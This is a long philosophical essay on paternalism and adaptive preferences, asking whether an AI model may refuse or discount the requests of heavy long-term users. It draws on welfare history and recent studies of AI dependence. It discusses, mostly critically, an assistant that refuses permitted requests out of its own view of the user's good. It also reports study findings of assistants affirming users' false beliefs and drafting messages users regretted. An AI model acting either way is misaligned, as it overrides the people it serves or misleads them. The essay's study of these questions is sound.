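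Habit is most likely to matter for the last condition. After ten years, she may make requests automatically. This hardly matters for the tax return. But if she asks for a career without first thinking about what she wants from her work, her request is less voluntary than it could be, and the ease of asking may be part of the reason.

But habit can also make a choice more a person's own. Feinberg says that choices made from ignorance, coercion or derangement can be as alien to us as somebody else's choices. Something the woman has done happily for ten years is not alien to her. In a passage that Begon quotes, Arneson points out that a person's settled values may include a liking for impulsive decisions and an aversion to careful thought. If the woman has always hated weighing up jobs, asking the assistant to do it may be very characteristic of her.

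Comfort can therefore make some requests less considered, and in that limited respect less voluntary, but the obvious remedy is to ask the woman whether she has thought about what she wants from her work. If she has, or does so now, and still wants the assistant to choose, a soft paternalist has no further ground for refusing, and continuing to refuse would be hard paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson (2005) describes a case in which someone deceives a smoker called Sally for her own good, replacing the weight she gives to the considerations with their own. An assistant that agreed with the woman about every fact, but refused her because it gave more weight to self-direction, would be overriding her in the same way.

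London and Heidari illustrate how rarely anything stronger than a question is justified. A man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend, who knows where he is going, drags him off it. London and Heidari think this is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose if he were paying attention, the man is unaware of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off harms him less than taking the wrong train would. The woman's requests almost never meet the condition about time, because career decisions are rarely that urgent.

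Some critics think soft paternalism allows too little interference, and others think it allows too much. The second group objects that it lets a helper step in just to check whether a choice is voluntary. If the woman makes thirty requests a day, thirty sympathetic questions about her independence would be a serious nuisance. George Tsai argues that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic, if it comes from distrust of her ability to weigh them and gets in the way of her own thinking. Whoever sets the threshold for "voluntary enough" may also set it to suit a prejudice. A company convinced that its heaviest users were its least competent could set the threshold so that those users always failed.

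Others think soft paternalism allows too little interference. If we respect people's choices because we value their control over their own lives, it seems odd to respect a choice that destroys that control. Mill himself would not let people sell themselves into slavery. The analogy would hold if the woman wanted to hand every future decision to the assistant irrevocably, but she is only asking it to pick a job that she can turn down on Monday.

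### Opportunities for whatever she may want

Sen judges how well people are doing partly by whether they can lead lives they have reason to value. In a 2006 article on Mill and Sen, the economist Robert Sugden saw this as a threat to liberty. If an opportunity counts only when people have reason to want it, somebody has to decide what they have reason to want, and may overrule what they do want. Sugden would value people's opportunity to get whatever they might come to desire, whether or not they could give good reasons for wanting it.

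Sugden's view suits people whose wants have changed, because it values the opportunity to satisfy either their old preferences or their new ones. It therefore avoids having to judge a person by one set or the other, a choice Witt thought arbitrary. The offer to choose a career for the woman is an opportunity for her even if she would have laughed at it ten years ago. Likewise, a clean water supply would have been an opportunity for the women in Andhra Pradesh before they had thought of wanting it.

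A critic of comfort can also draw on Sugden. In five years the woman may want to plan her own life again, and if she has forgotten how, she will have lost an opportunity that mattered. This is a good reason for the assistant to offer her practice, but a much weaker reason to refuse to help her, because refusing would take away one opportunity now to protect another that she may never want.

Mozaffar Qizilbash defended Sen against Sugden's criticism in 2011, denying that the capability approach threatens liberty in this way. His side has a good case if we separate judging how well someone's life is going from having the authority to interfere with it. A doctor can think that a patient drinks too much without having the right to take away his alcohol. Sen can likewise say that the woman has more reason to value a life in which she chooses her own work, and still leave the choice to her.

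This defense of Sen weakens the critic's case. If judging her life does not give anyone the authority to interfere in it, the assistant needs a further reason to refuse her request, even if the critic is right that she would live better by choosing for herself.

### The American argument over welfare

Governments have often had to decide whether help was bad for the people who received it. In the United States, the argument centred on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which gave cash mostly to poor single mothers. The political scientist Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* (1984) that the expansion of aid in the 1960s had made many poor people worse off. He invented a young, unmarried couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are expecting a baby. Under the rules of 1960, they do best if Harold takes a badly paid job and they marry. By 1970 they do better in the short run if they stay unmarried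 and live partly on Phyllis's benefits. Murray thought such choices were sensible but ruinous in the long run, and he proposed abolishing federal welfare and income support for people of working age.

In Murray's argument, Harold and Phyllis want the same things in 1970 as in 1960 and respond sensibly to new rules, so the argument does not depend on anyone's wants having changed. Other opponents of welfare went further and described reliance on it as a state of mind, often comparing it to drug addiction, which is much closer to saying that help distorts what people want.

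Nancy Fraser and Linda Gordon criticised this way of talking in "A Genealogy of Dependency" (1994), a history of the word. Before industrialisation, they argue, most people depended on a master, a landlord or a husband without particular shame. Wage labour then came to count as independence, although workers depended on their employers, and "dependent" came to describe paupers, slaves, colonised peoples and housewives. Once most of the old legal forms of subordination had ended, people increasingly explained any remaining dependency as a defect in the individual. They saw raising children on a husband's wages as a mother's job, but treated the same work done on public aid as a sign that she had a problem with dependency.

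A word's history can't show whether aid discourages work or marriage, so Fraser and Gordon do not refute Murray's claim about incentives. A more direct objection is that the real value of the benefits fell from the early 1970s while single motherhood kept rising. Murray's defenders could answer that behaviour doesn't simply change back when benefits shrink, but that answer assumes a lasting change in people, which his original argument did not require. They can also point out that many more single mothers took jobs after Congress replaced the programme in 1996 with one that had work requirements and time limits, although a strong economy and larger tax credits for low-paid workers helped as well. The rise in employment shows that many of these mothers could work, but not that they had previously lost the wish to.

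The debate also mixed two reasons for refusing help, saving money and doing the recipients good. Welfare costs taxpayers money, so a legislator could vote to restrict it without any view about what was good for the recipients. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski, whom MacKay quotes, complains that the conditions attached to benefits push recipients to live as the state thinks they should. MacKay replies that conditions are not paternalistic in themselves. He defines a policy as paternalistic only if it aims at people's good without their consent and is motivated by, or expresses, a low opinion of their ability to run their lives. A work requirement that a legislator supports purely to save money may be harsh or unfair, but it is not paternalistic in this sense unless it also expresses that low opinion. The two reasons are easy to separate in the woman's case because her requests cost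 next to nothing, so her assistant could not refuse them to save money.

The welfare debate offers almost no evidence about comfort. Cash benefits typically left the families well below the official poverty line. A mother who stays on benefits because the only job she can find pays less than she would spend on childcare has too few options, while the woman with the assistant has plenty. Even if long reliance on aid did weaken some recipients' wish to work, poverty, bad schools and dangerous neighbourhoods could have contributed, and the woman with the assistant faces none of these.

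The debate is better evidence about the people who judge requests. People with the power to refuse help were much quicker to see a character flaw in poor mothers than in people whose dependence looked respectable. An AI company could make the same mistake by worrying about a woman who wants a machine to choose her next job, but not about its own chief executive, who has relied on others to book his flights and answer his routine letters for ten years.

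## Evidence on whether wants adapt to comfort and to AI help

Whether an AI company has any reason to worry about its heaviest users depends partly on whether two assumptions behind the case against comfort are true. The first is that people get used to gains, so that what they have stops pleasing them and losing it hurts. The second is that people who have had a lot of help come to want more of it than they would later approve of. Economists have tested the first for decades, though with money rather than help. Most of the evidence on the second dates from 2025 and 2026.

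### Rising and falling incomes

Burchardt argued that past wealth can distort people's satisfaction just as past poverty can. She looked for this effect in ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey, an annual survey of the same people. She compared people who had the same current income but had reached it by different paths over the previous one to nine years. If satisfaction with money depended only on current income, the path would make no difference. She allowed for changes in family size and disability, which affect how far an income goes, and for some people always giving higher scores than others.

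Over the longer periods, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied than people whose incomes had stayed the same, while people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. Burchardt concludes that people adapt more to a rise in income than to a fall. From one year to the next, people whose income had just fallen were less satisfied than people with steady incomes, but surprisingly, people whose income had just risen were also less satisfied. She does not consider this firm evidence that people adapt in the short term.

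The finding about rising incomes has two possible explanations. People whose income rose may be as satisfied as those who always had that income because they have fully got used to the rise, or because their satisfaction never depended on past income. Only the first explanation fits the finding about falling incomes, where people who used to have more are less satisfied on the same money. Of Burchardt's two findings, this one better supports the argument from upward adaptation, since the discontent depends partly on what people are used to. But someone whose income has fallen may still be paying a mortgage he took on when he earned more, in which case part of his discontent reflects a real need.

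To find out how long a rise in income goes on making people happier, Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, used data on 7,812 people in western Germany between 1984 and 2000. Each year these people had rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In a simplified form, the equation that the economists estimated was:

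happiness = α₀ log y₀ + α₁ log y₁ + α₂ log y₂ + α₃ log y₃ + α₄ log y₄ + other influences

Here y₀ is this year's household income, y₁ is last year's, and so on, and α₀ is the immediate effect of a rise. A lasting rise keeps its full effect if the other four coefficients add up to zero, and has no effect left after four years if they add up to −α₀. The data ruled out a sum of zero and were consistent with a sum of −α₀, since no significant effect of income remained after the fourth year.

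Di Tella and colleagues then did the same for status, measured by job prestige. At a given income, people were happier when they moved to a more prestigious job. The data gave no good reason to believe that this effect faded within four years, though the test does not prove that people never get used to status. In the first year, a one-standard-deviation rise in status went with as much extra happiness as a rise of about half a standard deviation in income. Averaged over five years, it went with as much extra happiness as a rise of 2.85 standard deviations in income.

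The same economists also compared losses with gains, although they call these results exploratory. A person with an average income of 60,971 marks was about as happy as someone with 63,195 marks whose income had just dropped by 2,721 marks. The drop had cancelled the benefit of having over 2,000 marks more. This fits Burchardt's finding that people mind a fall more than they enjoy a rise.

If these results carried over to help, the woman with the assistant would soon take having her tax return filed for granted, as she would a pay rise, whereas a better job might please her for years. Help with her career would then bring the most lasting benefit, although that is the choice critics of comfort are most reluctant to leave to the assistant. But the Germans were responding to prestige, which depends on rank, so an assistant that found everyone a more impressive job would leave their ranking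 unchanged.

People on the political left adapted to income but not to status, while the reverse was true of people on the right. A helper who assumed that everyone gets used to money would therefore be wrong about many of the people asking for help.

### Lottery winners

Lottery wins, unlike many pay rises, don't come with longer hours or a new boss that might cancel out the pleasure of the money. In 1978 the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues reported that lottery winners were not significantly happier than other people. They attributed this to the winners having got used to their money. Their paper became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for adaptation, but it compared only 22 winners with 22 other people. Kim and Oswald (2019), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, point out that 32% of the winners had no educational qualifications, compared with 18% of the others,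 and that Brickman's team did not adjust for the difference.

Later studies used far more people but mostly had a different flaw, which Kim and Oswald call lottery-ticket bias. People who buy more tickets tend to win more, but someone who wins $1,000 after spending $1,000 on tickets is no richer, so there is no reason to expect him to be happier. Kim and Oswald added questions about tickets to a survey in Singapore, where players in their sample spent an average of S$1,687 a year and won S$353. Among 5,626 people, mostly aged between 50 and 70, those who had won more were more satisfied with their lives, but this showed up only after the researchers took spending into account.

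Oswald and Winkelmann's *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* presents German panel data as overturning Brickman's result. It estimates that a lottery win raises people's satisfaction with their overall income.

The Singapore survey covered only wins in the previous twelve months, so it cannot show whether the gain lasts. Kim and Oswald cite other relevant studies. In Britain, Gardner and Oswald (2007) found no benefit from medium-sized wins in the first year, but after two years the winners had better mental health than people who had won trivial sums. In Sweden, Lindqvist and colleagues (2018) found a positive link between lottery wins and later psychological well-being. A Dutch study with a strong design found no significant effect on happiness.

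A benefit that first appears after two years is the opposite of what habituation predicts. The lottery studies and the German income data may both be right, since a windfall can pay off a debt for good, while a pay rise tends to go to ordinary spending. If some gains last and others fade, the claim that people get used to comfort is too simple to justify discounting anyone's requests.

All of these researchers measured satisfaction, not what people ask for, and the two can differ. A man who takes his central heating for granted may ask for nothing else, and a woman who is delighted with her assistant may still give it thirty jobs a day. The scores may not reflect how people feel, either. Someone who answers "7" before and after her income doubles may have got used to the money, or she may now expect more of a life before she will call it an 8. Burchardt could allow for people who always give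 high scores, but not for people whose standard for a given score changes. A panel study that recorded what people asked others to do for them, before and after they got richer, would be more useful here.

### What people hand over to Claude

AI companies have records of requests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team used Claude models to classify and summarise the conversations. On test conversations that people also rated, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but this is a forgiving standard because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

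The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for this to happen. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant may lead the user to believe something false, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are spying on her.
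- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves it to the assistant to make decisions or carry out actions that depend on her values, such as what to say when ending a relationship.

Under this scheme, the tax return would count as a technical task with no potential for distortion. The letter and the choice of career both involve the third kind of distortion, but neither alone would be rated severe, because that rating is for people who hand over many decisions in several parts of their lives. Some of the most dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

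Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Most requests are therefore unlike the cases that worry critics of comfort, but help with personal letters belongs to the riskiest category.

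Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was also above average where users showed signs of having actually come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. It was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own.

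Such signs were very rare in the main sample. The researchers found evidence of a distorted action in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately. The researchers give "it wasn't me" as a typical phrase. These users wanted help and later did not endorse it, as a critic of comfort would expect. But part of their regret was about the result, and a person who writes her own disastrous message to an ex-partner will also wish she hadn't sent it. The users' complaint that the words were not their own is better evidence, because it would make sense even if the message had been well received.

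The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. For the same reason, they would have missed most people who sent a message and were still glad of it a year later. The ratings are also limited because users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them.

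*Who's in Charge?* does not treat every loss of skill as a harm. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because she did not need that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. Deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself either. The researchers acknowledge that users' approval may show the weakness of relying on short-term preferences, or may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If the second explanation is right, many users were getting what they wanted and would still approve a year later.

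The researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so the data cannot settle which explanation is right or show that earlier help made anyone ask for more. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different sorts of people may have started leaving ratings, but the researchers could not separate these possibilities.

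They also tested whether the ratings might lead a company to train its assistant to encourage this kind of deference. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and checked which ones a preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, so the preference model did not favour deference as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest.

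### Taking the help away

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by giving some people AI help, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the best-known trials of this kind, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises. They let some of about 1,000 high-school students use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics. These students did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4. A version designed to work more like a tutor reduced the harm.

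Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured performance and willingness to keep trying in three trials with a total of 1,222 people. About half of the participants could use GPT-5 while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip problems without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

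| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no earlier help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no earlier help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out people who could not solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that check by copying the answers. In the second trial, they tested everyone before the help began. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

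Later performance seemed to depend on how people had used the AI. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had never had help. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions from the start, even though their scores on the first test were similar.

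Liu and colleagues propose an explanation that links the two ways comfort might distort wants. When AI routinely finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect the task to take less time, so doing it alone feels harder. The researchers compare this to getting used to pleasures. Each time a person hands over a task, the next one seems like more effort, and she is more likely to hand that over too. If this is right, upward adaptation would help cause adaptation to passivity, in which people stop wanting to use their own powers. But the trials did not measure whether the work felt harder, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

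Skipping problems is also a crude measure of whether people want to use their abilities. Participants got about $3 for 15 minutes, however many problems they solved. Someone who will not struggle with a fraction on those terms may still be willing to struggle over a letter to her sister. The help lasted only minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over ten years.

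Professional programmers showed a similar pattern when they had something new to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks using an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete solution. That half scored about four points lower out of 27 on a later quiz without AI. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

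Again, the results varied with the kind of help people asked for. Four developers who had the AI write everything finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and better programmers may have asked better questions. But the results suggest that there are options besides doing all the work and refusing, such as explaining concepts.

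Shen and Tamkin also found a little evidence of second thoughts. Some of the developers who had used AI said afterwards that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention. But only about a quarter of the participants left comments, and the researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible. The developers had also just taken a difficult quiz, and they might not regret the shortcut a year later if the code worked and nobody had asked them about it.

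These experiments apply better to the niece, who has had an assistant since she was four, than to her aunt. The students and the programmers were learning something, and they learned less of it with AI. But Mill claimed that people lose powers they already have if they do not use them. Even in the trials with fractions, the people without AI had practised on a dozen or so problems before the test, so they may have warmed up while the others had not. The nearest thing to evidence of a loss is that, among people who had asked for answers, the share of problems solved fell by 11 percentage points from the first test, while it stayed about level among those without AI. Ten years ago the aunt could write letters and weigh up jobs, and none of these trials shows what a decade of help would do to such long-established abilities.

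The trials provide even less evidence about whether people want AI help again after it is removed. None of these researchers offered it back to see who would take it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. These participants may have come to depend on AI, but they may equally have wanted to finish a paid task quickly.

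*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles that comes closer to measuring demand. Participants made more requests to a simulated assistant when requests cost less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Adaptation isn't needed to explain the first result, because people buy more of most things when the price falls. The same effect may explain much of the woman's behaviour, since help that once meant paying an accountant or troubling a friend now takes her almost no money or effort. The second result may arise because people who find puzzles hard are likely both to ask for more help and to do worse without it.

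### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a person can go on wanting a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same split in people's feelings about AI companions. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

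Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. People's sadness when a conversation ended grew by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. The warm versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

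This is the best experimental evidence so far that contact with an AI can increase people's desire for it while their pleasure in it declines. The pattern resembles the one described by opponent-process theory, which Scitovsky borrowed to explain why comforts are painful to lose. But most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People are often sad when an evening class they enjoyed ends, even though they aren't addicted to it.

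Kirk and colleagues were also studying companionship rather than the kind of help the woman asks for. Participants rated the warm versions of the AI no more helpful than the cold ones, and these ratings changed little over the month, even though people tired of the AI's charm. If the same is true of help in general, an assistant that files tax returns may never produce the gap between wanting and liking that a flattering companion does.

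Some people describe their everyday use of AI as dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) attributed theirs to constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks, and some described distress when a chatbot was unavailable. People who call their own habit a dependence are partly disowning it, so these accounts are some evidence of wants that people do not fully endorse. But the accounts are self-reports, and heavy users of anything are likely to be upset when it stops working, even if they have good reason to want it, as commuters do when their train is cancelled.

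### Two weeks without AI

The closest thing to a test of whether people change their minds about AI help is a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks for some participants and for one day for the rest. Everyone then got access back, and two weeks later the researchers asked how much they were using AI.

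The people who had gone two weeks without ChatGPT reported using it less afterward than the others did, by a fairly large 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. Either the people who had gone without it had changed their habits less than they believed, or the change was too small to detect in a group of that size.

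They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, each by 0.18 standard deviations. Neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks without AI, only after they had it back. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such changes may take time to develop. Another possibility is that people feel most capable when they have help available and have recently found that they can manage without it. If so, occasional breaks from AI would benefit them more than permanently refusing them help.

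The trial was mainly about loneliness, which fell slightly during the two weeks and was still lower at the follow-up. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to an AI. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the time they spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference. This gives some support to the view that the number of years people have had help matters more than how many hours they use it, although a finding about loneliness is little evidence of what people want.

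Zhao's participants were free to use AI again, so any who used it less did so by choice, and a critic could not attribute that choice to sour grapes. In this respect the trial comes close to Khader's exposure test. But nobody asked participants to reconsider particular requests, and the trial does not show whether life without AI counts as a better condition.

The participants were also unusual because they had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who could not bear to give it up would not have signed up, and a critic of comfort worries about those people most. Only 442 of the 625 answered the follow-up survey, and people who had enjoyed the break may have been more likely to reply.

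### Separating habit from choice

A better study would focus on one kind of task, such as writing personal letters, and recruit people who had left it to an AI assistant for years. The researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. One would carry on as before, one would write their own letters for three months, and one would do the same but with lessons. Afterwards everyone could use the assistant as much as they liked. For at least a year, the researchers would count how often people asked it for letters and regularly ask whether they were happy with that choice.

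The group with lessons is necessary because a person may go back to the assistant either because she prefers it or because she still cannot write a decent letter. The results would then point to different explanations:

| What people do when the assistant is available again | Most likely explanation of their earlier requests |
|---|---|
| Both groups that took a break go back to it and are happy to | A settled preference |
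| Only the group with lessons asks for fewer letters | Lack of skill |
| Both groups ask for fewer letters and still do so a year later | Habit, or not having tried the alternative |
| Both groups go back to it and wish they had not | Something like addiction |

The long follow-up would address the possibility that three months of writing letters merely creates a new habit. Elster treats it as a sign of learning when a changed preference survives a return to the old circumstances, so people who had discovered something about letter-writing should keep doing it even when the assistant is available again. If they went back to using the assistant within a few weeks, it would be hard to tell whether they had resumed an old habit or returned to their true preference.

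Even a clear result would describe a group, not a particular person. Suppose a third of the people who took a break permanently asked for far fewer letters afterward. The assistant could then estimate that a long-term user's request has about a one-in-three chance of being a habit she would drop after a break. On the invented figures used earlier, it would have to be more than 75% sure before refusing her. The result would be a much better reason to suggest that she try writing her own letters for a month than to refuse her request.

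This study would show whether people's wants survive a break, but not whether years of help had produced them. To learn that, researchers would have to choose at random who got an assistant in the first place, and then wait. That is already difficult with adults, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to figures that Sharma and colleagues cite. For people like the niece it is nearly impossible, because few parents would let a researcher decide at random whether their child grows up with an assistant. Researchers would instead have to compare families that made the choice themselves, and those families would differ in many other ways.

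## Whether limits can keep discounting from justifying unlimited paternalism

Suppose researchers managed to run the experiment and found that ten years with an assistant make people ask for more help. Critics of comfort would have the evidence they now lack, but still no reason to refuse anyone's request. Ten years of doing things for themselves would have shaped the comparison group's wants too. Anyone who discounts one group's wants because of how they arose has to explain why the other group's should count in full.

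### Why shaping cannot be enough

The difficulty is a regress:

1. Circumstances shape every preference.
2. Suppose that a helper may discount a preference merely because circumstances shaped it.
3. Then a helper may discount any preference, and so any request.
4. The helper might reply that he discounts a preference only in favour of what the person would want in other circumstances.
5. But those circumstances would have shaped her preferences as well, so he may discount the replacement too, and whatever he puts in place of that.
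6. The critique therefore needs a limit that comes from something other than shaping.

Circumstances almost certainly shape every preference. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of psychology and economics and conclude that people form their preferences by dealing with tools, institutions and one another. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. Their apparent preferences also depend on whether they must choose between options, rate them or price them. So even asking the woman with the assistant what she wants may change the answer.

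A critic could say that comfort shapes people badly, whereas schools and friends shape them well. That may be right, but it relies on a view about what is good for people, and that view is the limit the argument requires.

Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed for AI systems that can change what people want. To avoid taking sides among the sets of preferences a person might have, the rule lets a system act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every one of them. Doing nothing always passes, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it often. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that already runs someone's affairs. If the assistant stopped answering the woman tomorrow, her wants would soon change. Kanwal and Tran conclude that nobody can say which changes in a person's preferences are improvements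 without a further commitment about values. Each of the limits that philosophers and AI developers have suggested supplies one.

### A minimum for everyone

Khader would discount a preference only if it conflicts with basic flourishing. According to the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it, and she leaves the details to discussion with the people concerned.

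All three of the woman's requests count under this limit, because granting them would still leave her caring for other people and planning most of her life.

OpenAI has a rule of roughly this kind. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes many instructions defaults that users can change, partly to avoid being paternalistic. A smaller number of "root" rules apply whatever the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025. The section discourages language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI thus treats ties to other people as a good that users cannot waive. But the rule is about how the assistant conducts itself, so it is no obvious objection to helping with a letter that may keep two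 sisters in touch, and even less of one to helping with a tax return.

This limit restrains helpers only while the list of basic goods stays short. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes building AI that actively helps people to live well, points out that what supports flourishing under scarcity may differ from what supports it under abundance. Most people would accept a list that includes food, health and safety, but comfortable people already have those. To object to the woman's letter, a critic has to add something like effort or self-reliance, and many people would reject that addition.

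Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of well-being into four families, and how well she seems to be doing depends on which one we use. If well-being is happiness, or getting what one wants, she seems to be doing well. If it consists of certain objective goods, such as autonomy and accomplishment, she may be missing some. If it consists in exercising human excellences, she is probably missing some of those. A minimum is supposed to let people act together without settling which theory is right, but a critic of comfort has to settle that before he can use the minimum to reach the conclusion he wants.

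Gradual changes are a further problem. Ten thousand requests might together take the woman below the minimum even though no single one does, and by the time the pattern is clear, she could have lost the ability the limit was supposed to protect.

### Keeping an ability without having to use it

A capability theorist would protect the woman's ability to do things for herself and let her decide whether to use it. Robeyns notes in LibreTexts that the capability approach treats adults as agents by default.

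Under this limit, the assistant would again do all three tasks. It would file the tax return and explain it well enough for her to notice a mistake. It would show her the letter before sending it. For the career, it would give its reasons, name the jobs it ranked second and third, and make it easy for her to say no.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a way to measure whether an AI system is a scaffold or a crutch. A system succeeds if it helps a person finish a task while she learns either to do it alone later or to monitor and control the work at an expert level. The second skill suits the woman better, because checking a tax return takes less time than preparing one and would still protect her from a bad assistant. The difference between a scaffold and a crutch shows up only over months or years, so a developer who looked at single conversations would miss it.

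Kanwal and Tran apply a similar idea to uncertainty. The less sure a system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour actions that keep her options open, including the option of changing her mind about what matters. An assistant unsure whether the woman would like nursing could find her a three-month hospital placement before suggesting that she sell her house to pay for a degree. This caution affects which career the assistant recommends but gives it no reason to refuse to recommend one.

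Some abilities fade unless people use them. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in a simulator because they so rarely face one in the air. If planning a life is like that, nobody can protect the woman's ability to plan without getting her to do some planning, and it becomes harder to separate having a capability from using it. Making her practise is also harder to justify than making pilots practise, because it would mainly protect her, while the pilots' practice also protects their passengers.

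Offering her practice may not be enough either. Khader argues that extra choices or income empower people only if their lives go better as a result. An assistant could offer the woman letter-writing lessons, for example, and she might never open them. Robeyns adds that adaptation may lead someone to believe that an opportunity she has is not really open to her or that she ought not to take it, and others would then mistake her resignation for a free choice.

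One partial answer is that a lost ability matters less if the person can get it back. The woman wrote letters for years and could probably write a decent one again after a few weeks of practice. If the assistant would teach her whenever she asked, she has lost little by being out of practice. Her niece, who has had an assistant since she was four, has nothing to get back, so the case for offering her lessons early is much stronger.

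### Trying life without the help

Khader's exposure test might show whether the woman would keep her preference, but Khader states the condition in two ways. In the version that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, people might be persuaded to change the preference after examining it and living under better conditions. In the version that LibreTexts quotes from a few pages later, we do not think the person would have formed the preference under better conditions.

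The two versions can give different results. Suppose the critic is right that a life with less help is a better condition. If the woman had lived that way, she would probably never have thought of leaving her letters to an assistant. Under the second version, this counts against her preference even if she writes her own letters for a year and then goes back to the assistant without regret. The same reasoning would count equally against a preference for central heating. Only the first version lets her show that she stands by her preference.

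Even so, a good talker might persuade people out of almost anything. The test restrains a helper only if someone actually carries it out, and if both sides say beforehand which result would clear the request. For letters, the procedure might be:

1. The assistant suggests that the woman write her own letters for a month, and she is free to decline.
2. Before she starts, they agree on what will settle the matter. For example, if she asks for letters again after the month and is still happy with that two months later, the assistant will drop the subject.
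3. She can stop at any time, and after the month the assistant offers its full help again.
4. If she goes back to it, the result stands until something new happens, such as her sister complaining that the letters sound strange.

Without the agreement, a critic could explain away any result. If the user gave up the assistant, he could say she had come to her senses, and if she kept it, he could say the habit was even stronger than he had feared. Mill did something similar when he assumed that people who sink into indolence must already have lost the capacity for anything higher.

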